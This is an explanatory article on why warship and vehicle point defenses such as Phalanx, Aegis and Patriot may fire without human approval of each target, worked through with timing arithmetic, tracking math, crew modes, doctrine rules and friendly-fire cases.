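# Automatic point defense: why militaries let some weapons fire without human approval of each target

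## What is point defense, and why is there no time to approve each shot?

Point defense is the defense of one ship, vehicle or site against weapons that are about to hit it. The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun on warships that shoots at missiles in the last couple of kilometers of their flight. Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, the naval term for a short-range gun or missile launcher that serves as a ship's last layer of defense. Kunstmann (2025) reports in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that most large modern warships carry some type of close-in weapon system. On land, an active protection system does the same job for a tank. Its sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and a small interceptor destroys it just before it hits. Armies also place guns and missiles around bases to stop rockets, mortar shells and drones.

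Many of these weapons can fire automatically, meaning they can select a target and shoot at it without a person approving that particular target. A computer uses repeated radar readings to build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. If the track meets the stored criteria for an incoming weapon, the gun fires. Navies have used automatic fire since Phalanx entered service in 1980, including navies that insist on a human decision almost everywhere else. The usual explanation, that there is no time to ask anyone, is true of some attacks but not others, and simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

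Area defense, by contrast, covers a wide region. A cruiser with long-range missiles can protect a whole formation of ships, and a Patriot missile battery on land can protect several bases. The boundary between the two is not sharp. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) cites US joint doctrine, which counts a missile unit guarding an airfield or a carrier strike group as point defense, even though a carrier strike group spreads several ships over a large stretch of sea. In practice, the two differ in who decides. An area air defense commander runs the battle over a whole theater and must keep track of everyone's aircraft there. Commanders often delegate the authority for point defense, the U.S. Air Force notes, and the unit under attack only has to judge whether the object on the screen is about to hit it.

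A ship protected by another ship's long-range missiles still needs its own last layer of defense. Ousborne explains in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that unfavorable geometry gives one ship few chances to shoot down a low-flying missile aimed at another. Ships also sail alone or close to shore, where land hides missiles from radar, commercial aircraft and merchant ships make threats harder to pick out, and the crew of a truck-mounted launcher can fire and drive away.

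### Approving, supervising, or absent

Weapons can be grouped by how much people are involved in firing them, and much of the vocabulary for the three levels comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Specialists call this "human in the loop". An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. If a person watches it and can stop it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, or "human on the loop". If nobody is watching, or nobody could step in, it is "human out of the loop", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates with full autonomy.

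The US scheme treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, so a gun that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon system even if a sailor sits ready to switch it off. Semi-autonomous weapons can also be highly automated. The machine may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even pick the instant to fire, provided that a person chose what to fire at. According to the Congressional Research Service, the categories depend mainly on what the operator does, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is.

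An operator can remain in the loop without approving missiles one at a time. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model, does not qualify. So a sailor who picks out four tracks on a screen and releases weapons against them has approved the targets. If the sailor instead authorizes fire at anything fast, low and inbound for the next hour, the machine selects the targets, and the sailor has not approved them. This second arrangement makes automatic fire controversial, and close-in weapons rely on it when time is shortest.

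A weapon that can operate without human approval is not always used that way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can carry out a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. The same hardware could therefore fall under either heading. The same is true of point defenses. Phalanx and the Aegis combat system, which coordinates sensors and weapons on many US warships, both have fully automatic modes that a crew can leave off.

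### Two lost ships

Navies took point defense seriously after missiles began to sink ships. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles. It was the first time antiship cruise missiles had sunk a warship, according to Brock University, where the operations researcher Michael Armstrong studies missile combat. Egypt Today's *Memory of the day Israeli destroyer Eilat is sunk* reports that the captain ordered evasive action, but the first missile hit just above the waterline, the second hit two minutes later, and another boat fired two more about an hour later. Forty-seven sailors died, according to CIMSEC's *The Impact of Insignificance*, an article on the Israeli navy's recovery from the loss.

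The Bulgarian naval officer Kojukharov (2005) writes that Eilat's captain feared only submarines. He saw two small boats on his radar screen but ignored them because they looked no different from boats he had sunk a few months earlier. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, Eilat's sinking caused a panic abroad, which sharply sped up work on point defense.

The Styx flew fairly high, at a hundred meters or more. The Exocet missile that hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, flew a few meters above the waves at roughly 300 meters per second. An Argentine jet had launched it from tens of kilometers away. Twenty of the crew died, and the ship sank under tow six days later. Sheffield had no close-in weapon system, and the Royal Navy began fitting Phalanx to its ships that year.

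The sinkings of Eilat and Sheffield are good evidence that a ship needs a last layer of defense, but neither clearly shows a crew running out of time to approve a shot. Eilat was a Second World War destroyer whose guns had little chance of hitting a missile. Sheffield's crew fired no weapons or decoys, although the crew of a sister ship, HMS Glasgow, had detected the approaching aircraft and passed on a warning. Whether the last layer of defense should fire by itself depends on how many seconds the crew has.

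### How many seconds

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile that flies low enough stays hidden until it is close. The distance follows from Pythagoras. Take an antenna at height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, and draw the line that just grazes the surface. Its length *d* satisfies *d*² = (*R* + *h*)² − *R*², which is very nearly 2*Rh*. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using an Earth radius 4/3 as large as the real one, a convention that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* sets out. With that larger radius, about 8,500 km, the grazing distance comes to 4.12√*h* km when *h* is in meters. The missile's own height adds a second stretch of the same form:

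$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{antenna}}}+\sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right)$$

If the antenna is 20 m above the water and the missile flies at 4 m, the missile comes into view at about 27 km. At 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 89 seconds. A supersonic missile flying at 800 m/s takes about 33 seconds.

The missile's low flight path causes most of the problem. The same subsonic missile at 100 m, roughly where a Styx flew, would appear at 60 km and leave more than three minutes to respond. An airliner at 10,000 m is above the horizon at 430 km. Raising the antenna has a limited effect because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling the height to 40 m, which would take a very tall mast, moves the horizon out to 34 km and adds about 25 seconds against the subsonic missile and less than 10 against the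 supersonic one.

These figures are best cases, because radar cannot always detect a missile that is above the horizon. In Ousborne's example, the missile is at 12 feet and the antenna at 100 feet. At 10 nautical miles, well inside the horizon, the echo in the common search-radar bands is weaker than in the shorter-wavelength X-band by a factor of about 40 in one case (16 decibels) and about 500 in the other (27 decibels). Radars of the early 1990s took several more seconds to form a track, a delay Ousborne wanted to cut to less than one second. Small missiles, coastal clutter and jamming reduce the detection distance further.

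The crew cannot spend all of the remaining time deciding either, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose that a supersonic missile appears at 27 km and the ship launches an interceptor 15 seconds after detection. By then the missile is less than 15 km away. An interceptor that averages 600 m/s meets it a little over 6 km from the ship, and if it misses, about 8 seconds are left to try something else. If an officer takes another 15 seconds to study the track and approve the launch, the missile is 2.7 km away when the interceptor leaves. The two then meet about 1.1 km from the ship, if the interceptor can work at so short a range, and there is no time for a second try. Even a hit may send wreckage into the ship, a risk that Ousborne attaches to very short-range intercepts in general. The speeds and delays here are illustrative, but with other values, time spent on approval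 would still reduce the distance at which the defense can act.

A close-in gun is used at the last stage of this process, when the other defenses have failed or the radar found the missile late. The subsonic missile covers the last 2 km in 6.7 seconds and the supersonic one in 2.5. In 2.5 seconds a person can press a button, but not also notice a new track, check whether it might be a friendly aircraft and decide whether to fire, all early enough for the shells to reach the missile. Kunstmann describes close-in weapons as built for automated responses faster than human reactions. Tanks have even less time, since a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 m away at 300 m/s arrives in half a second. Even the simplest human response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, takes about half of that.

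These times also limit what a supervisor can do. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. An alert supervisor may well manage that in 89 seconds. A supervisor with half a second is unlikely to stop the current shot but can still stop the next one.

### One operator, many missiles

When radar picks up a single subsonic missile at the horizon, 89 seconds is enough time for a person to approve the shot. Attackers know this, so they send more than one. A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defense can handle one by one.

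Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds per target to look at the track, check for a reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, decide and give the order. If all the missiles cross the horizon together at 300 m/s, the operator can approve shots at five of them in 75 seconds. The sixth approval would come at 90 seconds, one second after impact. If the missiles travel at 800 m/s, the operator can approve shots at only two. In general, one operator can approve shots at no more than *T*/*a* targets, rounded down, where *T* is the time to impact and *a* is the time per approval.

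| Threat | Distance at the start | Speed | Time to impact | Approvals at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic | 27 km | 300 m/s | 89 s | 5 |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 27 km | 800 m/s | 33 s | 2 |
| Subsonic missile, final stretch | 2 km | 300 m/s | 6.7 s | 0 |
| Supersonic missile, final stretch | 2 km | 800 m/s | 2.5 s | 0 |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 150 m | 300 m/s | 0.5 s | 0 |
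| Slow drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 s | 13 |

Five is an optimistic estimate, because by the time the operator approves firing at the fifth missile, it is about 4 km away and the interceptor has not yet left the ship.

The timing of the attack matters as much as its size. If one missile appears every 20 seconds, an operator who needs 15 seconds for each can keep up for as long as the ammunition lasts. The operator may run out of time when several arrive together, and manufacturers have long sold missiles that can do so. Ousborne noted in 1993 that the French and Swedish makers of three antiship missiles advertised near-simultaneous arrival, achieved by controlling the missiles' thrust or sending them along routes of different lengths.

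One way to keep human approval during a larger raid is to work faster. At 5 seconds per target, the operator can approve shots at 17 subsonic missiles, though such a brief look may not allow much judgment, especially after many in a row. Another way is to add operators, who then have to agree on who takes which track. The most promising option is to approve the raid as a group, which would still count as human selection under the US definition. This works well if the missiles arrive close together from a direction where nothing friendly is flying, but badly if they come from several sides or if a few appear after the operator has given the order.

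Automatic fire raises the number of incoming missiles needed to saturate a ship, but enough of them can still do it. Many ship-launched interceptors need a radar on the ship to illuminate the target during the last part of the intercept, and a ship has only so many of these fire-control channels. Ousborne listed their limited number on frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships among the main reasons why even a small raid could overwhelm such a ship. A computer that decides in a tenth of a second removes the delay for approval, but these interceptors must still wait for a free channel.

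### Where the argument from time stops

A propeller-driven drone that flies at 50 m/s takes 200 seconds to arrive if the defenders detect it at 10 km. In that time, an operator could check its track against the flight plan, call the neighboring unit and point a camera at it, with time to spare. A military that wants to fire automatically at that drone needs a reason other than lack of time. The saturation argument would apply again if thirty such drones came at once, because a single operator who spends 15 seconds on each could check only thirteen before they arrived. The argument from speed would also apply again if the defenders detected a drone late, since at 500 m it is 10 seconds away.

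The strength of the argument that there is no time to approve each shot therefore depends on the situation. The argument is overwhelming for a tank under rocket attack and very strong for a ship's gun in the last 2 km. It is weak for a lone subsonic missile at the horizon and does not apply to a lone slow drone. A rule that permits automatic fire for a whole type of weapon because it was built for emergencies will also permit it when there is no emergency.

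Where the argument does hold, people still make decisions, but they make them earlier. They choose whether the weapon waits for approval or fires by itself. They choose the settings that fix the engagement envelope, which is the region of space and the range of speeds, heights and headings within which the weapon may fire. They also decide whether the ship enters a crowded strait or stays in open water, and whether friendly helicopters fly through the gun's field of fire or around it. Ousborne openly recommended this shift in 1993, proposing that operators near a hostile coast manage the weapons through rules laid down beforehand "rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time".

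The Congressional Research Service reads current US policy in a similar way. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Service takes this to mean that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not that a person must control it by hand. People can exercise this kind of judgment calmly, with charts and flight schedules in front of them, instead of under fire. The weakness is that a captain who sets the gun to automatic at the mouth of a strait is deciding about every object that will match the settings until someone changes them, including objects nobody on board has seen yet, while an officer who approves a single shot is looking at one object.

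## How does a machine recognize an incoming munition?

A computer recognizes an incoming missile almost entirely by the way it moves. The software takes an object's speed, height and heading from its track and checks whether they match those of a weapon about to hit the ship. Engineers call this pattern of motion a kinematic signature. The check is mostly simple geometry. Many of its mistakes come from harmless objects that move like missiles.

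### From echoes to a track

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo to get the distance, while the direction of the beam gives the bearing. A single echo could come from a missile, a wave, a bird or a hillside. *Track-While-Scan Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains how a computer tells them apart. The processor divides the surrounding space into small cells and records on every sweep which cells returned an echo. A cell that returns an echo sweep after sweep probably holds something stationary, such as an island, so the processor marks it as clutter and ignores it. A moving object leaves each cell too soon to be marked this way.

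When an echo appears in an unmarked cell, the computer sets a "gate" around it, a box of space to check on the next sweep. The first gate has to be large because nobody yet knows where the object is going. In the chapter's example, it allows for 2,000 yards of range and 10 degrees of bearing. If a second echo appears inside it, the two positions give a rough velocity, and the computer sets a much smaller gate (120 yards and 1.5 degrees) where the object should be next. A reliable track usually takes three or more sweeps.

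From then on the computer predicts a position, measures it and corrects the estimate. In one dimension, and leaving out acceleration, the correction is

$$\hat{x} = x_p + \alpha\,(x_m - x_p), \qquad \hat{v} = v_p + \frac{\beta}{T}\,(x_m - x_p)$$

where $x_p$ and $v_p$ are the predicted position and velocity, $x_m$ is the measured position, $T$ is the time between sweeps, and α and β are constants that the designers choose. Suppose the computer expects a missile at 9,700 m, closing at 300 m/s, and the radar measures 9,720 m. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and one second between sweeps, the new estimate is 9,710 m and 296 m/s, so the next gate goes at 9,414 m. The estimate falls between the forecast and the reading because both contain errors. Larger constants make the track follow a real turn sooner, but they also make it follow every measurement error. According to FAS, this simple filter copes badly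 with violent maneuvers, and most systems use a more elaborate version called a Kalman filter.

Navies automated tracking long before they argued about automatic fire. According to an estimate in the same chapter, even a well-trained and rested operator can update at most six tracks every two seconds, and only for a short time.

Waiting for more sweeps reduces false tracks but uses up seconds. If random noise put an echo in a given gate on 1 percent of sweeps, three in a row would happen by chance once in a million tries. Real clutter is less random. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx*, a 1997 article by Rzemien and Roulette from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes "sea spikes", strong echoes that may come from breaking waves and that last several seconds. The first Phalanx search antenna turned 90 times a minute, so a three-second spike could return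 four or five echoes in a row. One remedy, which *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (2001) describes for a US ship self-defense system, is to set the delay before reporting a track according to the amount of clutter around the ship.

Phalanx also uses the Doppler effect to measure speed toward or away from the ship more directly. An approaching object shifts the phase of the radar wave from one pulse to the next, while echoes from land, sea and rain keep a nearly constant phase. Rzemien and Roulette explain that a radar can filter on this difference to pick out a missile even when those echoes are orders of magnitude stronger than the missile's.

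### Will it hit the ship?

According to NavWeaps, Phalanx's software applies three tests to judge whether a tracked object is a threat. The object must be getting closer, its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust, and it must be able to maneuver to hit the ship given its heading and speed. Height also matters, and the search radar can estimate it by comparing the strength of the object's echo in the radar's horizon beam with the strength in a higher beam.

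The geometry behind the first and third tests is the calculation of closest approach. Put the ship at the origin, and let **r** be the object's position and **v** its velocity, both relative to the ship. If the object flies straight on, its position after *t* seconds is **r** + **v***t*. The distance is smallest when the derivative of |**r** + **v***t*|² is zero, which gives the time of closest approach and the miss distance:

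$$t^{*} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^{2}}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}\,t^{*}|$$

If *t** is negative, the closest approach is already in the past and the object is moving away.

Suppose an object is 5,000 m ahead of the ship and 200 m to one side, so **r** = (5000, 200) m, and its velocity is **v** = (−300, −10) m/s. Then **r**·**v** is −1,502,000 and |**v**|² is 90,100, so the closest approach comes after 1,502,000/90,100 ≈ 16.7 seconds. The object is then at about (−1, 33) m, which is 33 m from the ship's center. The ship may be 150 m long, so the object is a threat.

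If only the sideways speed changes, so that the velocity is (−300, +30) m/s, the heading shifts by less than 8 degrees. The closest approach then comes after 16.4 seconds, at about (69, 693), and the miss distance is roughly 700 m, so the object is not a threat if it stays on a straight course.

The projection becomes more reliable as the object gets closer. An error of 1 m/s in the sideways speed changes the predicted miss distance by 17 m when the object is 5 km away, but by about 60 m when it is 18 km away.

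Missiles can also turn, so a test that looked only at the straight-line path would be easy to fool. The second object could still hit the ship if it began at once to turn with a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², half the acceleration of gravity, which is gentle for a missile. If it waited until five seconds before its closest approach, it would need almost six times the acceleration of gravity. This is why Phalanx's third test concerns what the object could still do, and why software may keep a track under watch after the straight-line forecast has cleared it. (Rocket defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome project the path to the ground instead, to predict where a rocket will land.)

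### Phalanx from search to cease-fire

The published sequence begins after the crew has switched on the gun, loaded it and set it to automatic. The system can then do everything by itself, although the operator keeps a manual override, according to FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. The distances below come from NavWeaps, and the times assume a missile flying at 300 m/s.

| Step | Distance from the ship | Time to impact |
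|---|---|---|
| Search radar picks up the missile and the software starts a track | 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | 62 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | 31 s |
| Gun opens fire | about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | 12 s |
| Missile enters the gun's listed maximum effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s |

Threat evaluation takes place between the first two steps. The software applies its tests to each track, discards outbound objects and ranks the rest. It can rank six, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes how people and computers share this work in air defense generally. In Phalanx's automatic mode, the software does all of it.

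At about 5 nautical miles, a second radar with a narrow beam takes over tracking the leading threat and measures its position precisely enough to aim a gun. The software computes where the missile will be when the shells arrive, and the mount swings to point there. The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles or at another distance the software calculates. Two nautical miles is well beyond the listed effective range, so the gun starts firing before the missile is close enough for it to be most effective. The published ranges are approximate, since FAS lists the true one as classified.

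Once the gun fires, Phalanx's tracking radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the missile, and the computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it. This was unusual when Phalanx was new. An ordinary gun relies on a prediction, so any error in the allowance for wind, barrel wear or the ship's roll affects where the shells go. Phalanx measures the combined effect of all those errors. If the stream of shells passes 2 m to the left of a missile that is 1,000 m away, the gun has to swing right by two thousandths of a radian, whatever caused the miss. NavWeaps reports that the third shell is usually on target, which seems optimistic because at 3,000 rounds a minute the third shell leaves 0.04 seconds after the first, when the first has flown less than 50 m.

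The shells carry no explosive, so they destroy a missile by setting off its warhead or by damaging its body so badly that the airflow tears it apart. The software therefore counts a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it suddenly changes speed and direction while breaking up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing, and the search continues.

The gun needs to stop firing promptly because a full 1,550-round magazine lasts only about 21 seconds at the later models' rate of 4,500 rounds a minute. Reloading took 10 to 30 minutes on the first version and still takes a few minutes on later ones, which is far too long during a raid. According to NavWeaps, from 1988 the designers matched burst length to the type of target so that the gun could engage more missiles with one magazine.

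### Why the test works against missiles

A missile has to fly to its target, so it cannot avoid the one pattern that the software checks for, a fast approach on a course that leads to the ship or close to it. This is true whether the attacker launches it from a ship, a truck or an aircraft, and even if the attacker makes it harder for radar to detect. Most harmless traffic lacks that pattern. An airliner may be as fast as a subsonic missile, but if it passes directly overhead at 10,000 m, its miss distance is 10,000 m. Merchant ships and fishing boats are far too slow. Out at sea, few things other than weapons fly fast and low straight at a warship, and the main exceptions are military jets.

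The rule is also fixed, so the same track with the same settings always leads to the same result, and engineers can find out in advance what the gun will do. In 1975 the US Navy mounted a Phalanx prototype on the hulk of the destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at it, and the gun shot all of them down. In 1977 trials on USS Bigelow, the system picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. After the Falklands War, the Navy put Phalanx on another empty destroyer, the Stoddard, and spent a year firing many kinds of target at it, some with live warheads. Later tests there led to new software for missiles that dive or turn hard.

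Trials of this kind show how the gun responds to targets the testers thought of, but surroundings are harder to anticipate. Ships near large land masses had many false alarms, because strong echoes from land overloaded the radar receiver and upset the threshold for detection. When Rzemien and Roulette's laboratory recorded raw radar data aboard the Stoddard off California, the echoes from land were at least ten times stronger than the design model had predicted. That model had implied that the radar would not detect land more than about 32 km away.

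In 1995, fifteen years after Phalanx entered service, the laboratory found another fault that produced false detections in ordinary conditions, on a ship in the Arabian Gulf. False detections rose sharply whenever the ship's two Phalanx mounts were transmitting at once, except on one day when the sea was completely smooth. Rzemien and Roulette found that pulses from one radar were reaching the other at intervals that slightly distorted the echoes from the waves. A small change in pulse timing fixed the problem. A false detection does not by itself make the weapon fire, because it must first form a track and then pass the threat tests.

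### Harmless objects that move like weapons

The tests fail when something harmless moves like a weapon. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, descends fast toward the antenna, and so does a jet approaching an airfield beside the radar. In Kuwait in 2003, a British Tornado starting its descent matched the criteria that a US Patriot battery used for such missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) called those criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would exclude more aircraft but might miss an unfamiliar missile.

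Slow drones cause a different problem, because the minimum speed that keeps birds, helicopters and light aircraft off the threat list can also exclude them. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 m/s flies about as fast as a small private plane, and a hovering quadcopter may be slower than a gull. If the crew lowers the minimum enough to include drones, it also lets in much of the harmless traffic. A helicopter hovering near the ship has no closing speed, so the filter rejects the echo from its body along with echoes from the waves. The radar can still detect the Doppler shift of its spinning blades, which may identify it as a helicopter but doesn't show whether it is hostile.

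The latest version of Phalanx has an infrared camera to deal with helicopters, drones and small fast boats, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Operators can use the added control stations to identify a target by sight before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. Motion alone was a poor guide to these targets, so the designers relied on a person. When the Navy tested the camera against small boats in the 1990s, the operator started the firing. The search radar detected the boats well enough, but Rzemien and Roulette warned that the question of false alarms was still open and would need attention before anyone automated the tracking of boats.

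Some false tracks come from clouds, chaff or debris rather than vehicles. Chaff consists of metallized strips that a ship fires to confuse a missile's radar, but it can confuse friendly radars too. FAS explains that clouds and chaff in a high wind change so quickly that they do not look stationary, so the computer may start a track on them. A speed test should remove most of these tracks, since chaff drifts with the wind, but in 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri. Debris is harder to exclude by speed because pieces of a missile that has just broken up briefly keep much of its velocity, and some may still be heading for the ship.

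None of these tests measures allegiance or intent. They would flag a friendly jet flying fast and low straight at the ship, and miss a hostile aircraft circling at a distance to direct an attack. Many air defenses also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may just have a broken transponder. Phalanx does not use IFF, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's way.

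### When harmless traffic outnumbers missiles

Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if real missiles are rare enough. Suppose that over several months a ship's radar forms 100,000 tracks on harmless objects and 10 on missiles. The threat test catches 99 percent of the missiles and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless objects. It raises about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. If engineers reduce the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged to 0.01 percent, about half of the alarms are still false.

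Now suppose the same ship, with the original test, sails into a battle in open ocean, where the radar forms 10 tracks on missiles and only 100 on anything else. The expected number of false alarms is 0.1, and about 99 alarms out of 100 are real. The software and its error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of traffic.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was close to the first case. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at about 4,000 to 1. Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft. This was only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted such mistakes as 18 percent of all Patriot engagements.

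## What do crews decide when a warship's defenses fire automatically?

A crew can decide when its threat software may fire the weapons, though it can do little during a deployment about how often that software makes mistakes. On a US warship, the crew controls firing with a mode switch for the Phalanx gun, a key that disables the missile launchers and, on ships with the Aegis combat system, rules that the officers write months in advance.

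### Phalanx's two modes

Phalanx has two main modes, automatic and manual. In automatic mode, the computer chooses the target and fires. In manual mode, the computer still searches, tracks and tests each track, and it displays a signal recommending fire when a track passes, but a sailor has to fire the gun. In stand-by, the gun has power but engages nothing. The sailor can work from a panel near the mount or a remote one in the combat information center, the room where officers direct the ship in combat. Early mounts had a crew of three, and according to NavWeaps, later ones may have a single person at a monitoring station.

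Manual mode delays firing by a few seconds. Phalanx normally opens fire when a missile is about 3.7 km away. If the sailor takes 3 seconds to notice the signal, glance at the track and fire, a missile flying at 300 m/s is still 2.8 km away when the shooting starts, which is beyond the gun's effective range. A missile flying at 800 m/s is only 1.3 km away, less than two seconds from impact. Manual mode is therefore reasonable against one subsonic missile if someone is sitting at the panel, but poor against a supersonic one.

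In automatic mode, the operator can use a hold-fire control to override the computer and break off the engagement. Otherwise the gun fires, so an operator who hesitates for 3 seconds can let it fire up to 225 rounds.

The sailor at the panel can change the gun's mode, but the captain decides beforehand when to change it. *Battle Orders*, a slide from a US Navy course for ship commanders, says a captain's standing orders should at a minimum cover several subjects, including the choice of equipment modes. The slide's notes also cover how much latitude to release weapons the captain will give the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the combat information center. On some ships, the gun's own panel matters less. According to FAS, a later version of Phalanx can run as part of a larger network, in which the ship's command system sets the gun's mode.

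The mount also limits where the gun can fire. Naval guns have firing cutouts, which stop a gun from shooting while its barrel points at the ship's masts, funnels or decks. Phalanx also turns only about 150 degrees to each side, according to NavWeaps, leaving a blind sector of about 60 degrees behind the mount. Two mounts can cover each other's blind sectors, but some destroyers have only one. The American destroyer USS Gravely has a single Phalanx on top of its rear superstructure, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. If a missile approaches through the middle of the blind sector, the ship must turn 30 degrees before the gun can aim at it, which takes 15 seconds if the ship turns at two degrees a second.

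Cutouts protect only the ship's fixed structure, so the crew must choose a mode and course that keep everything else safe, such as a helicopter that has just taken off or a friendly ship a kilometer away.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Phalanx applies much the same tests wherever the ship goes, apart from a few adjustable limits. Aegis, whose main radar can follow more than 100 objects at once, gives the crew far more to decide. The crew controls Aegis's automatic behavior with if-then rules called doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving US Navy commander, lists what a statement can test about a tracked object: its range, bearing and height, its speed and course, how close it will pass, its identity, its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. A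 statement can identify matching objects as hostile, for example, or assign a weapon to them.

In *Army of None*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2018) describes four settings for engaging a track. He watched a crew demonstrate each one in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to launch in the demonstration |
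|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Prepare the shot step by step and fire | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a positive action before launch | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and launches | Nothing, but can intervene | A few heartbeats |

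Despite its name, Auto SM still needs a person's consent to fire, so only Auto-Special fires automatically. A crew can use both settings by writing one statement that applies Auto SM to aircraft and another that applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Even in Auto-Special, no missile can launch until someone turns the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, which cuts the electrical connection to the launchers. If the key is out or the switch shows red, the weapons cannot fire, even if the software sends a command to fire. In the demonstration, the tactical action officer turned the switch to green when the captain ordered it, then back to red as soon as the missile had launched. The crew also showed that it could destroy its own missile in flight a few seconds after launch.

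The rules take months to prepare. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training center when Scharre visited, explained that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts them before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons the ship may meet. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew activates the rules with the launchers disabled and watches for any local traffic the ship would have fired on. This is a good test of how the rules treat fishing boats and airliners on an ordinary day, but, as Scharre points out, it cannot show how they will work in a war, when the traffic is different and an enemy may be trying to exploit them.

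Crews also need to test statements together, because several may apply to the same track. A package of 20 statements has 190 pairs that could overlap. Galluch's crews check these overlaps in advance so that they can activate a whole package with one button in a mass attack. But Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships and found that much of their distrust of automatic operation came from not fully understanding how the statements interact.

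### One rule, two tracks

Real doctrine statements are secret, but it is easy to invent a plausible one. Suppose a captain expects missile attacks from a coast to the east and approves this rule:

*If an air track is within 25 km, on a bearing between 040° and 130°, below 150 m, faster than 250 m/s, and has given no valid friendly IFF reply, treat it as hostile and launch two interceptors in Auto-Special.*

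The captain activates the rule, and an officer turns the launcher key to green. Two tracks then appear, an antiship missile and a friendly jet returning low over the water.

| Condition | Missile | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Range under 25 km | 24 km: yes | 18 km: yes |
| Bearing 040° to 130° | 085°: yes | 070°: yes |
| Height under 150 m | 5 m: yes | 120 m: yes |
| Speed over 250 m/s | 290 m/s: yes | 260 m/s: yes |
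| No valid friendly reply | No reply: yes | Valid reply: no |
| Result | Launch | No launch under this rule |

The missile meets all five conditions about 83 seconds before it would hit, and the computer launches unless someone stops it. The jet meets only four because its transponder replies, so the computer does not launch. If the transponder fails, the jet meets the fifth condition too, and the computer launches at it. In both cases, the computer compares five numbers or signals with five limits. The captain decided, perhaps weeks earlier, that a fast, low object from the east that does not reply is an enemy.

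The captain also decided what the rule would ignore. A missile on a bearing of 200° does not match, even if it is clearly attacking the ship, so the crew must have another statement for that direction or fire at the missile manually. The rule also has no condition on heading, so a friendly jet with a dead transponder would match even while flying away from the ship. Adding a limit on how close the track will pass to the ship would fix that, but a missile approaching along a curved route might then match later than the captain would like.

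The machine checks whether a particular track meets the conditions, using measurements that contain errors. At 18 km, an error of a tenth of a degree in the radar's upward angle changes the estimated height by about 31 m. An aircraft at 170 m, above the captain's limit, could be measured at 139 m and meet the conditions. The captain can allow for this by setting the limit lower than seems necessary, at the risk of missing a higher missile.

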